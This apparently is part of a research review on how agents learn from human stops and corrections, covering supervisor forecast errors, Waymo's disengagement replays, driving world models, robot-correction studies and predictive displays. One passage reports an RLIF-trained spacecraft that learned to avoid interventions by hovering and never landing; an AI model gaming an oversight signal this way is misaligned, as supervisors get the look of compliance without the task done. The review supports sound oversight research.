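In Gao and Lee's model, people who get no information drift back toward their initial belief. This drift would undo the optimist's correction, because the supervisor's estimate would fall below 30% and they would let the arm run again. It would not help the pessimist, whose initial belief was the problem.

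### Behavior that nobody stopped

When the supervisor does nothing, we see the outcome but not what they thought of it. Someone who let the robot pass and then watched it break the vase did not approve of the breakage. A supervisor may also let the robot continue because its behavior is acceptable, though far from what they wanted.

In one test from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a simulated supervisor stops a spacecraft only when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, which penalizes the step before an intervention, taught the spacecraft to stay away from the ground, so it avoided stops but never landed.

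They explain the failure by describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving more weight to earlier steps. Call this table of frequencies $d$, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor stops action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's rate of stops is then

$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[\phi(s,a)\big].$$

The possible tables form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Because the rate of stops is a weighted sum of the frequencies, the policies with the lowest rate of stops form one of its faces. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single point, and avoiding stops is the same as doing the task well. The face contains many policies, some of them useless, if the supervisor stops only one disastrous action.

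Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor's stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face. When the difference is large, the learner needs something besides the stops to choose between policies, and no rule for choosing is right for every reward function. Their method, RIFT, keeps the agent close to its policy from before any stops, assuming that this policy already contains some knowledge of the task. RIFT landed the spacecraft in the test where RLIF hovered.

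The difference was especially large when the supervisor reacted late. With stops based on the value of each action, RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time when stops came at once and 1% when they came 32 steps late, while RIFT stayed at 99%. But RIFT depends on the earlier policy. When the researchers gave it one trained only to avoid stops, which landed about half the time, RIFT barely improved it.

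Unnecessary stops did more damage than an occasional failure to stop, because they ended the run and hid everything that would have come later. RIFT still landed 91% of the time when the simulated supervisor wrongly interrupted about 90% of otherwise acceptable runs, but only 61% of the time when it interrupted 99% of them. All the supervisors in these tests were programs. With people, the learner also has to allow for inattention and overly optimistic forecasts.

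### Replaying what the car would have done

If the agent is a computer program, its developers can run it again from the moment of the stop. Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, did this for its 2019 test driving around Phoenix. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, report on 6.1 million miles driven with a trained operator behind the wheel who could disengage the system at any time. For each disengagement, they estimated what would have happened otherwise:

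1. They gave the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data. They used the same software version that had been driving the car.
2. They simulated the car's path over the next few seconds and checked whether it overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions, including how long they take to react and how hard they can brake or swerve.
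4. If the paths still met, they estimated how severe the collision would have been.

The third step matters because a disengagement changes what other people do. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. A replay in which the Waymo car kept slowing but the car behind followed its recorded path could show a rear-end collision that would never have happened.

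The simulations produced 29 contacts, including two real collisions that would have been worse without the operator. Five would probably have set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and 16 were so minor that no injury was likely. In four cases, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right when another car tried to pass it on the right. The operator disengaged each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car turned and hit the other car. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact.

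Most of the operators were not forecasting a collision, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were wrong 99.9% of the time. Schwall and colleagues count every end to automated driving as a disengagement, whatever the reason, and note that only a "tiny fraction" had to do with safety. If 29 contacts amount to less than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 30,000, that 1% concerned safety, and that all 29 contacts fell in this group. Nearly one in ten of the safety-related disengagements would then have prevented a contact.

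Even in that group, a disengagement with no simulated contact can be a good decision, because the break-even probability is low when a crash is far worse than a takeover. The simulation cannot show how large the risk was, because its models of other road users give only one response to each situation. Suppose that in each of 100 disengagements, a crash would have followed if the other driver was looking at a phone, and that one driver in twenty was. On average there would have been five crashes, so an operator who estimated a 5% risk each time would have been right, but a simulation in which every driver watches the road would produce none.

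Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements without a simulated contact might have ended in a real one. They call such simulations "informative, but not definitive" and suggest assigning probabilities to several possible responses, which would give a better basis for judging the operators. Checking the operators' forecasts would also require a record of what they expected, or an experiment in which researchers decide beforehand what the agent would have done.

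### World models

Waymo's replay used sensor data recorded along the path the car actually took. The longer the simulated car follows a different path, the less this data matches what its sensors would have picked up. A *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what a camera would see after a given action, could in principle supply the missing views. Developers already present these models as a way to explore what might have happened. For example, in February 2026 Waymo described one that can simulate a past drive along a different route.

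Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that the usual way of querying them leaves out important evidence. The model receives the video up to some moment, $H$, and an alternative action, $a'$, and generates a future $Y$. It does not receive $R$, the recording of what happened afterward. It therefore draws from the first of these distributions, although the question is about the second:

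$$p(Y\mid H,a') \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(Y_{a'}\mid H,R).$$

Here $Y_{a'}$ is the video that the camera would have recorded on that particular occasion if the car had done $a'$. Suppose a driver takes over near a side street, and two seconds later another car pulls out of it. If a car pulls out on 10% of such occasions, a good world model given only the video from before the takeover will show one pulling out in about 10% of the videos it generates. But the recording shows that a car did pull out this time, and it would probably have done so even if the driver had not taken over.

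To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action. They built 186 cases in which another car emerged from a side street, cut in or braked. For each case, they recorded the original run, a similar run without the event, and a run in which their car sped up, slowed or stopped. They scored the videos generated by world models from 0, which matches the run without the event, to 1, which matches the correct alternative. Two models that received only the earlier video scored 0.38 and 0.31, so their output was closer to the run without the event.

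The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when the researchers added evidence from the later recording. They estimated the distance to everything in each recorded frame, worked out how the scene would look from the car's new position, and had the world model fill in the parts the camera had never recorded. In a simpler version of the method, using frames from half a second too early lowered the scores to about 0.4, so the gain came from matching the right moment.

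This method is reliable only for events that would have happened whether or not the agent was stopped. The predictions covered one second, and the other cars followed fixed scripts that ignored the researchers' car. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have waited for a moving car might step out because the supervisor had stopped it. The recording would then show the pedestrian crossing, and copying this into the alternative future could produce a collision that would not have happened if the car had kept moving. Estimating how others would have reacted to the agent requires a model like Waymo's.

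A world model also needs input about what the agent would have done. For a self-driving car, getting that input still means running the driving software, whose reaction to each generated image would affect the next one. An error in the images could make the software brake for a car that wasn't there.

Software agents are sometimes easier to replay. If a user stops a coding agent that works on a copy of the files, developers can save the state of the copy and let the agent finish there. They would need to do this many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the agent deletes the wrong folder in 3 of 20 runs, the risk was roughly 15%. Replaying works less well when the agent's next step is to send an email, because the reply would have to come from someone who never received the email.

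Developers can test any of these estimates on runs that nobody stopped, by hiding the ending and comparing the prediction with what happened. However, these runs went ahead because they looked safe to a supervisor, so a simulator that predicts them well may still do badly on the situations that made supervisors press stop. Where a failure would do little harm, researchers can test those situations too, by recording each press of stop but letting a random share of the runs continue. If supervisors press stop on 200 runs, and 5 of the 20 allowed to continue fail, about a quarter of the stops were needed, though with so few runs the true share could easily be 10% or 45%.

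## What goes wrong when the supervisor misjudges the agent

A supervisor who wrongly predicts what an agent will do may stop it unnecessarily or fail to stop it when they should. They may also prevent harm by luck, when they stop the agent because they expect a different harm. For example, a user might stop a coding agent because they think it is about to delete a folder of tests, when it is actually about to overwrite a settings file.

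On the planned-path reading, a learner draws a different conclusion from each of these errors:

| Error | What the supervisor expected | What the agent did or would have done | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary stop | A broken vase | A safe pass | The supervisor dislikes this route |
| Missed stop | A safe pass | A broken vase | The supervisor does not mind a broken vase |
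| Needed stop, mistaken reason | Deleted tests | An overwritten settings file | The supervisor wants the settings file left alone |

### What a learner takes from each error

In the example of the plate and the vase, under hypothesis A, a safe pass is worth 2 points, a broken vase −10 and halting 0. Under hypothesis B, the supervisor dislikes the route, and going on is worth −3. If the learner initially gives B a probability of only 20% and knows that the robot would pass safely, using the route is worth $0.8\times 2-0.2\times 3=1$ point on average, so the robot uses it.

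Now the supervisor, fearing for the vase, makes one unnecessary stop. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the planned-path reading raises B to 43%, and the average value of the route falls to about −0.2, so the robot gives up a safe route that the supervisor would have been happy with. If the learner knew that the supervisor had forecast a 60% chance of breakage, B would instead fall to 18%, and the route would still be worth about 1.1 points. Once the robot avoids the route, it also stops making the safe passes that could have corrected the supervisor's forecast.

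A missed stop misleads the learner even more in this example. Under a third hypothesis, C, the supervisor wants the plate delivered and does not care about the vase, so going on is worth 2 points whatever happens. The learner starts out thinking A and C are equally likely. The planned path runs into the vase, but the supervisor expects a safe pass and does nothing. If the learner assumes the supervisor knew the planned path, it calculates that they would have let the robot continue only 0.7% of the time under A, compared with 73% under C, so it puts C at 99%. On the forecast reading, the supervisor believed they were allowing a safe pass, which is worth the same under A and C, so both stay at 50%.

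The missed stop shifts the odds by a factor of about 109, whereas the unnecessary stop shifted them by a factor of 3. The first shift is larger because knowingly allowing a 10-point loss would be a far stranger choice than turning down a 2-point gain. The mistake occurs only if the planned path hits the vase. If the robot had planned a safe pass and slipped, the planned-path reading would correctly leave the odds unchanged.

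When a supervisor makes a needed stop for a mistaken reason, the mistake is hard to notice because the result looks right. The coding agent learns to leave the settings file alone, which may suit the user this time. But the user may want it to edit that file on other occasions, and the learner has gained no evidence about the tests, which the user was trying to protect. Only a record of what the user expected could expose the error, because replaying the agent from the moment of the stop would confirm that harm was coming.

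### Corrections of a weak and a strong robot

To count these errors, researchers have to know what the agent would have done. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) knew this because they fixed the robot's behavior in advance. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 trials, in which it had to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color. Left alone, a weak version of the robot would succeed in 25% of trials and a strong version in 75%. In half of the failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong color, and in the other half it missed the holes.

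The arm also moved in one of three styles. It took a short, efficient path, exaggerated its path to reveal the target early, or disguised the target by first heading elsewhere. Ten people supervised each combination of robot and style, and they could push the arm onto a different path whenever they wanted. They believed that the arm was learning from them and that each success would earn them money, but the arm followed a script and everyone received the full bonus.

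Wang and colleagues expected trust to drive the errors. People would trust the strong robot and so overlook its failures, and they would distrust the weak robot and so correct it needlessly. The reported averages run the other way on both counts:

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of failing trials | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of succeeding trials | 2.0% | 9.8% |

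The style of motion made no significant difference to either rate.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people develop high expectations of a strong robot and step in at any sign that it may fall short, while they let a weak robot continue until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of corrections supports this. When the arm moved efficiently or revealed its target early, people corrected the strong robot with about 15% of its path left, but the weak robot with only 4% to 5% left. Similarly, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate automated aids that are good but imperfect, perhaps because they expect them to be flawless and so give their errors too much weight.

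However, the figures for missed corrections do not fit the rest of the paper. Thirty people supervised each robot, so the weak robot had 1,440 failing trials and 480 successful ones. At the reported rates, people would have corrected it about 1,287 times, but the paper's appendix lists 1,411 corrections. Swapping the two missed-correction rates gives about 1,409. For the strong robot, the reported rates imply 608 corrections and the swapped rates imply 567, while the appendix lists 539. This suggests the paper reports the two rates the wrong way round. If so, people missed more of the strong robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, and only the result for unnecessary corrections is surprising. A later paper from the same group, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), repeats the result for unnecessary corrections but does not mention the one for missed corrections.

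The result for unnecessary corrections also persists with practice. When Wang and colleagues left out the first 32 trials, people still needlessly corrected the strong robot in 9.1% of the trials where it was succeeding, and the weak one in 2.1%. But the standard deviation across participants was 17 percentage points for the strong robot, so a few people probably account for many of the unnecessary corrections.

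This is a problem for any learner that uses the robot's track record as the supervisor's forecast. Someone who has seen a robot succeed three times out of four should be slower to step in than someone who has seen it fail three times out of four. People who knew how the strong robot moved when it was succeeding may have taken a small deviation as a sign of failure, which would be a change in the forecast. Or they may have held it to a higher standard, which would be a change in the reward function. The experiment cannot separate these explanations without a record of what participants expected at each moment.

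### How much a correction reveals

To infer from a correction whether the robot was about to fail, a learner needs to compare how often people correct failing trials and succeeding ones. Based on the reported averages, people were about 44 times as likely to correct the weak robot on a failing trial as on a succeeding one (88.7% against 2.0%), and about 10 times as likely with the strong robot (97.2% against 9.8%). If the missed-correction rates are indeed swapped, the ratios become 48 and 9. Either way, a correction was good evidence of a coming failure with both robots, and four to five times stronger evidence with the weak one.

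The share of corrections that were needed also depends on how often the robot fails. Going by the averages, about 99% of the weak robot's corrections and 77% of the strong robot's came on failing trials. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between these shares, perhaps because unnecessary corrections varied so much from person to person. If a robot failed in only 1% of trials and people reacted as they did to the strong robot, about 91% of their corrections would be unnecessary. A learner that weighted every stop equally would therefore learn increasingly from unnecessary corrections as the agent improved.

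These were physical corrections, and bare stops may produce different error rates. Pushing an arm takes effort, which may discourage needless corrections, whereas pressing a button takes almost none. A correction also shows the learner where the shape should go, so Wang and colleagues consider unnecessary corrections less harmful than missed ones, which can teach a robot that a failure was correct. An unnecessary stop includes no demonstration, so a learner using the planned-path reading can learn only from the safe path that was interrupted. Corrections can also be poor demonstrations. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of stalled robot arms, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, according to the trained expert policy.

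The supervisor's experience with the robot also matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once per recording by sending the robot somewhere else. The researchers then simulated the rest of the mission and compared the area explored with the area the robot had covered alone.

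The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the five experienced operators, often as soon as the robot stalled, and their interventions did not significantly change the area explored. Yet they were about as confident, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average against the experienced operators' 6.8. The experienced operators waited longer for the robot to free itself, but one said after stepping in that it would probably have recovered if given a little more time.

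In one of the four recordings, the robot did better alone than with human help, perhaps partly because of where people sent it rather than their decision to step in. The robot made a mistake only near the end of that recording, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants recognized this mistake. If a log recorded only that the robot later went wrong, the other participants' interventions would seem necessary, although they had stepped in for other reasons.

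### When the supervisor misunderstands the task

A supervisor can predict which action an agent will take and still be wrong about what that action will lead to. There may then be no reward function that both satisfies the supervisor and produces the result they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, prove this for people who write reward functions, rather than for people who stop agents.

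In this framework, a person has expectations, such as which states the agent should reach and which it should avoid. The person also has a model of the task, $\mathcal{D}^H$, which may differ from the real task, $\mathcal{D}^R$. The person accepts a reward function if every policy they think it could produce would meet their expectations in $\mathcal{D}^H$. The reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in $\mathcal{D}^R$ violates an expectation. The theorem is that for some combinations of $\mathcal{D}^H$, $\mathcal{D}^R$ and expectations, every reward function the person would accept is misspecified.

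The proof is an example with two switches:

1. The agent can press the left or the right switch. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing after that.
2. The person wants the agent to reach the safe state. They believe that the left switch leads there, but in fact the right one does.
3. They therefore accept only reward functions that make pressing the left switch the best choice.
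4. With any of these, the agent presses the left switch and ends up in the unsafe state.

A reward function that favored the right switch would produce the result the person wants, but they would reject it because they expect it to lead to the unsafe state.

The example works because the reward depends on the agent's actions and the agent takes no action in the final states, so only pressing a switch can earn a reward. If a reward function could score the final state directly, the person could reward the safe one, and this would work in both their model and the real task. The theorem is therefore less of a concern for a learner that can score outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them.

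Suppose a supervisor wrongly believes that a robot will always break a vase if it passes on the left, and so stops every such pass. A learner that scores routes will infer that the left side is bad. A learner that scores whether the vase breaks, and separately models the supervisor's belief about what breaks it, can infer that the supervisor wants the vase intact and that the left side is fine. The supervisor will still stop the robot there until their belief changes.

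Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that an agent recover the person's expectations instead of a single true reward function, since expectations still apply when the person's model of the task is wrong. Their method assumes that the agent knows this model, $\mathcal{D}^H$. The person may want the agent to avoid any state that no optimal policy in the model visits, and to reach any state that every optimal policy visits. The agent looks for a policy that satisfies all these possible wishes in the actual task, and if it finds none, it asks the person about the states that conflict.

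On simulated grids, the method needed between 1 and 14 questions per task on average, and it is guaranteed not to choose a policy that violates an expectation. An adapted version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward function as evidence of the true one, chose policies that violated between 1 and 6 expectations on average. Every answer in the simulation was correct, but a confused person might answer some questions incorrectly.

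### Forecasts that lag behind the agent

An agent that learns from stops keeps changing, so a supervisor's forecast that was accurate last week may be wrong today. For example, a robot used to cut a corner close to a glass door, but learned to swing wide after its supervisor stopped it several times. The supervisor has not noticed the change and stops it again in the same place, expecting it to cut the corner. Under the planned-path reading, this stop counts against the wide turn that the earlier stops taught. If the robot goes back to cutting the corner, the supervisor will take this as proof that they were right to stop it. MILE's assumption that people have an accurate mental model of the robot also fails in this case.

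How long a supervisor's forecast lags depends on how they weigh old evidence. Suppose they estimate the agent's failure rate from every run they have watched, counting each equally, and stop the agent whenever the estimate is above one in six.

- **The agent improves.** It fails in 40% of its first 50 runs, and then an update cuts the rate to 5%. The supervisor would have to watch another 100 runs to the end before their estimate fell to one in six. In practice they would be stopping those runs, and so would not see them succeed.
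- **The agent gets worse.** It fails in 5% of its first 50 runs, and then an update raises the rate to 40%. The supervisor lets another 25 runs go ahead, ten of which fail, before their estimate reaches one in six. If the failures were part of the plan, a learner on the planned-path reading treats all ten as approved.

A supervisor who gave recent runs more weight would adapt faster, but evidence suggests that people often give early runs more weight. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants' trust in an automated aid depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiments, a robot's success likewise raised trust more when it came early than late.

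Software updates cause the same problem all at once. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how people who rely on an AI system learn when to accept or reject its output. An update can make this knowledge obsolete. Their joint performance with the system then drops substantially and recovers only as they adjust, which may take longer if they cannot tell what the update changed.

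*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should preserve users' expectations when they update a system. It represents a user's mental model as a list of the cases in which the user trusts the system to be right. On this view, an update that removes ten errors can still do harm if it adds one in a case that users have stopped checking. If the system is a supervised agent, the supervisor would probably fail to stop it when it makes the new error.

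Sometimes a supervisor's standards rise while the agent stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines this possibility for language models, using about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 by people who judged models before learning their names. The paper attributes complaints about declining models to rising standards, as its title indicates. As with changed goals, a learner that assumed fixed standards would wrongly attribute any increase in stops to the agent's behavior.

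### Predicting what a language model will do

Supervisors of software agents have to predict what a language model will do, which people find difficult. A person who can solve a hard equation can usually do simple sums, but in a language model, one ability is a less reliable sign of another. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected data on how people generalize from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people choose to give them. People may trust a model on questions where it fails because it impressed them on others.

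Experience corrects this only partly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried their expectations from one kind of task to the next. A user who has just watched a coding agent fix a difficult bug may therefore let it run a careless command that deletes data. After watching it fail at something trivial, the same user may interrupt a correct change to a database. A learner that uses the planned-path reading would attribute both decisions to the user's preferences about data and databases.

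Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to correct a supervisor's forecast of its behavior. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained one model to read a single example of another's reasoning and predict its behavior, such as whether it would give the same answer if run again. The trained model did better than what the paper calls naive readers of the same text, so the reasoning contained clues to future behavior that were not apparent on the surface.

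People also expect a model to choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much to share, and then predict what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus if their predictions were close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individual predictions also leaned toward the participant's own choice. Participants with more experience of such models predicted no better. People predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than the model's.

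He and colleagues describe both tendencies with a simple model. Let $a$ be what a person would choose, $\bar a$ the average human choice and $y$ what the AI system actually chooses. The person then expects

$$\hat y=\rho\,a+(1-\rho)\,\bar a+\kappa\,(y-\bar a),$$

where $\rho$ measures how far they project their own preferences onto the system, and $\kappa$ is the share of its departure from human choices that they anticipate. A person with an accurate forecast has $\rho=0$ and $\kappa=1$.

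The model can also describe the supervisor of a robot. Suppose people on average want a robot to pass a vase at a distance of 30 cm, the robot leaves 20 cm, and an unusually careful supervisor wants 100 cm. If $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are both one half, this supervisor expects

$$0.5\times 100+0.5\times 30+0.5\times(20-30)=60\text{ cm}.$$

A supervisor with average wishes would expect the robot to leave 25 cm, only 5 cm more than it does, while the careful supervisor is wrong by 40 cm. The careful supervisor is therefore likely to let the robot set off and realize only late that it is passing too close. He and colleagues expect newer models to match people's average predictions better, but think people will go on projecting their own preferences.

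This projection makes the learner's task harder because the supervisor's forecast now depends on their reward function, while the forecast formula treats the two separately. The more unusual a preference is, the more the supervisor overestimates how well the agent will respect it, and the less reason they see to stop the agent in advance. A learner that treats the absence of a stop as approval will therefore be most wrong about unusual preferences, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

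## Ways to make the forecast more accurate or visible

Showing supervisors what the agent is likely to do next can correct their forecasts. It also helps the learner, because the log then includes what the supervisor was looking at when they pressed stop.

### Displaying a predicted path

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tested such a display with simulated cars and robot arms. Once a second, their system predicts where the car would be at each tenth of the next second if it held the action the agent has just chosen, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The supervisor sees these positions as dots, red if they lead to a collision and green if they are safe. Participants were told to take over only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted.

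The method also gets several lessons out of each takeover. Suppose a car is drifting toward a parked van and the supervisor steers left. The learner records that steering left, $a_h$, is better than the agent's action, $a_n$, at the car's current position. It records the same preference at the next four predicted positions, which the car never reached. For each position $\tilde s_i$, training then reduces

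$$-\log\sigma\big(k\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s_i)-k\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s_i)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ is a constant. This makes the supervisor's action more probable relative to the agent's. The agent also learns to copy what the supervisor did while in control.

Applying the preference to positions further ahead covers more of the dangerous ones, but the supervisor's action is less likely to be correct in the later ones. Steering left may be correct now but put the car in a ditch a second later. In the driving task, four predicted positions worked best.

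Five people supervised the driving task. After 10,000 steps of training, the agent completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best rival method, and it needed fewer steps of human control (2,900 against 4,900). With a simulated supervisor, it reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while the best rival reached 56% after 10,000. The simulated supervisor used the predicted path to decide when to take over under every method, so the display cannot explain that gap. Without the preferences, success fell from 81% to 42%. Cai and colleagues do not compare people who supervised with and without the display, so the results are weak evidence of how much it improved the supervisors' forecasts.

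The prediction assumes that the agent will repeat its current action for a full second, but the agent chooses a new one at every step. Suppose an agent is driving a car out of a bend with a radius of 50 meters at 10 meters per second and is about to straighten the wheels. If it held its steering for the full second, the car would end up about a meter to the side of where it will really be, enough to cross the line in many lanes. The prediction therefore shows the car leaving its lane, and the supervisor takes over.

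That takeover is a response to the displayed path, which was neither the planned path nor the true continuation. A learner can still interpret the takeover correctly if it uses the displayed path as the forecast and the supervisor believed the display. Cai and colleagues found that their method still outperformed the alternatives in the driving task when they added random errors of up to a quarter of the prediction's size. Consistent errors are a bigger problem here than random ones, because a supervisor who sees the same false alarm in every bend will learn to ignore it.

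Even a fairly good display leaves the supervisor uncertain. Suppose a robot would break a vase on 10% of its passes, and its display warns of a collision before 90% of those passes and 20% of the safe ones. After a warning, the vase has a 33% chance of breaking. That is above the one-in-six threshold from the plate-and-vase example, so the supervisor should stop the robot after every warning, even though two-thirds of those stops will be unnecessary. A learner that treated the warning as a sure prediction would wrongly conclude that the supervisor had been certain the vase would break.

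### Displaying the agent's own plan

A display can instead show the agent's computed plan. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators wore a headset that drew a real robot arm's next 30 planned actions, covering 1.5 seconds, in the space around it. The arm carried out only the first ten before planning again, so the display was reliable for only the next half-second.

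While the operator was in control, the headset kept showing what the arm would have done from its current position. The method, PHIL, treats each of these plans as worse than what the operator did instead, except the last, because the operator handed back control after seeing it. But an operator may keep control just to finish a movement, in which case PHIL wrongly counts an acceptable plan as rejected.

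This experiment comes close to a test of the planned-path reading. The researchers collected corrections from operators who saw the plans and from operators who only watched the arm. They then trained the arm either to copy the corrections or to prefer them to its own plans. Each figure below is the share of 25 test runs that succeeded:

| Task | Plans not shown, copying | Plans not shown, preferences | Plans shown, copying | Plans shown, preferences |
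|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 36% | 40% | 68% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24% | 24% | 28% | 52% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 16% | 36% | 40% |

Treating plans as rejected helped on three of the four tasks when operators had seen the plans, though on the lemon task by only one run. It never helped when operators had not seen them, and sometimes seemed to hurt. This would be expected if people can reject only plans they know about.

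Another possible explanation is that the arm also learned movements for recovering from errors, because operators without the headset often stepped in after an error and their corrections included those movements. The training also seems fragile. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of corrections, preference training succeeded in only 0% to 20% of runs, worse than with either kind alone.

### Approving each action

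The supervisor can also check an action before the agent starts it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends playing the next motion as a transparent animation so the operator can look for collisions.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person checked every action of agents learning to play three Atari games. The person saw the game state and the proposed action, and could block the action and substitute a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over. The agent never moved its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong or shot its own barriers in Space Invaders, both of which were forbidden. In Road Runner, where it was not allowed to lose a life on the first level, its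 death rate was one-fiftieth that of an unsupervised agent.

When supervisors are asked to approve an action, they know what the agent will do next, but they still have to predict what will follow. A user may read every word of a database command and approve it without realizing that it will delete last year's orders. Blocking the command shows the learner exactly which action the user rejected, but not which consequence they feared.

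Saunders and colleagues limited this problem by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment. The person had to recognize that something bad was about to happen, but did not need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different because the mistake that causes it may come hundreds of frames earlier, when the movement still looks harmless. A supervisor would have to forecast the rest of the rally to block that mistake.

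Checking every action also takes a lot of time. The time needed is

$$C = t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per decision, $N$ is the number of catastrophic actions the network needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of actions the person has to check to find one. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 actions. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take about 110 days.

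### Motion that is easier to read

A robot can also reveal what it is doing by how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. *Legible* motion lets someone who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement, while *predictable* motion matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

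Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define both with a cost function $C$, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. To infer the goal, the observer asks which goal would make the movement so far look efficient. If we consider only the cheapest way to complete the movement, and all goals are equally likely at first, the probability of goal $G$ is proportional to

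$$\exp\!\big(-\big(C[\xi_{S\to Q}]+C^*(Q,G)-C^*(S,G)\big)\big).$$

Here $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, and $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost between two points. The expression in the inner brackets is the extra cost of the detour if the robot is heading for $G$.

For example, suppose a robot hand is reaching for a glass that stands 20 cm to the right of a can. The hand starts 40 cm in front of the midpoint between them, and each centimeter of travel carries a penalty of 0.2. If the hand moves straight toward the glass, then after 20 cm the observer assigns a 70% probability to the glass being the target. If the hand first swings right until it is directly in front of the glass, that probability is 82% after the same distance, and the whole path is only about 1.5 cm longer.

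The more a robot exaggerates its motion, the less its path resembles what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration improved legibility up to a limit, beyond which people became confused and less confident about the robot's goal. A supervisor who has just told the robot to fetch the glass might also mistake the swing to the right for a fault.

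Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of legibility on how accurately people corrected their robot arm, although legible motion should help supervisors stop the right runs. The study had so few people per style that this is weak evidence of no effect. For the strong robot, a difference between two styles would have been clear only if their rates of unnecessary corrections were about 15 percentage points apart. The average rate was lower than that, so the study might have missed the benefit of even a style that eliminated unnecessary corrections.

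Legibility also helps with only part of the forecast, since it can show that a robot is reaching for the glass but not that its grip will slip. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification when its motion cannot make its intentions clear.

### Teaching people the policy

Supervisors could learn an agent's policy beforehand so that they need fewer cues while supervising. Participants in the MILE study did a simple form of this by watching three attempts before they started, but the study did not test whether this improved their forecasts.

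*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) compared ways of teaching people to predict a robot's path. Thirty-nine people watched a simulated robot move through small grid worlds, where its choices included whether to cross mud or take a longer route. They then practiced on new grids. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their predictions, and a third corrected a wrong path and explained the error. All three groups received feedback. Participants took a test at the end of the lesson, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

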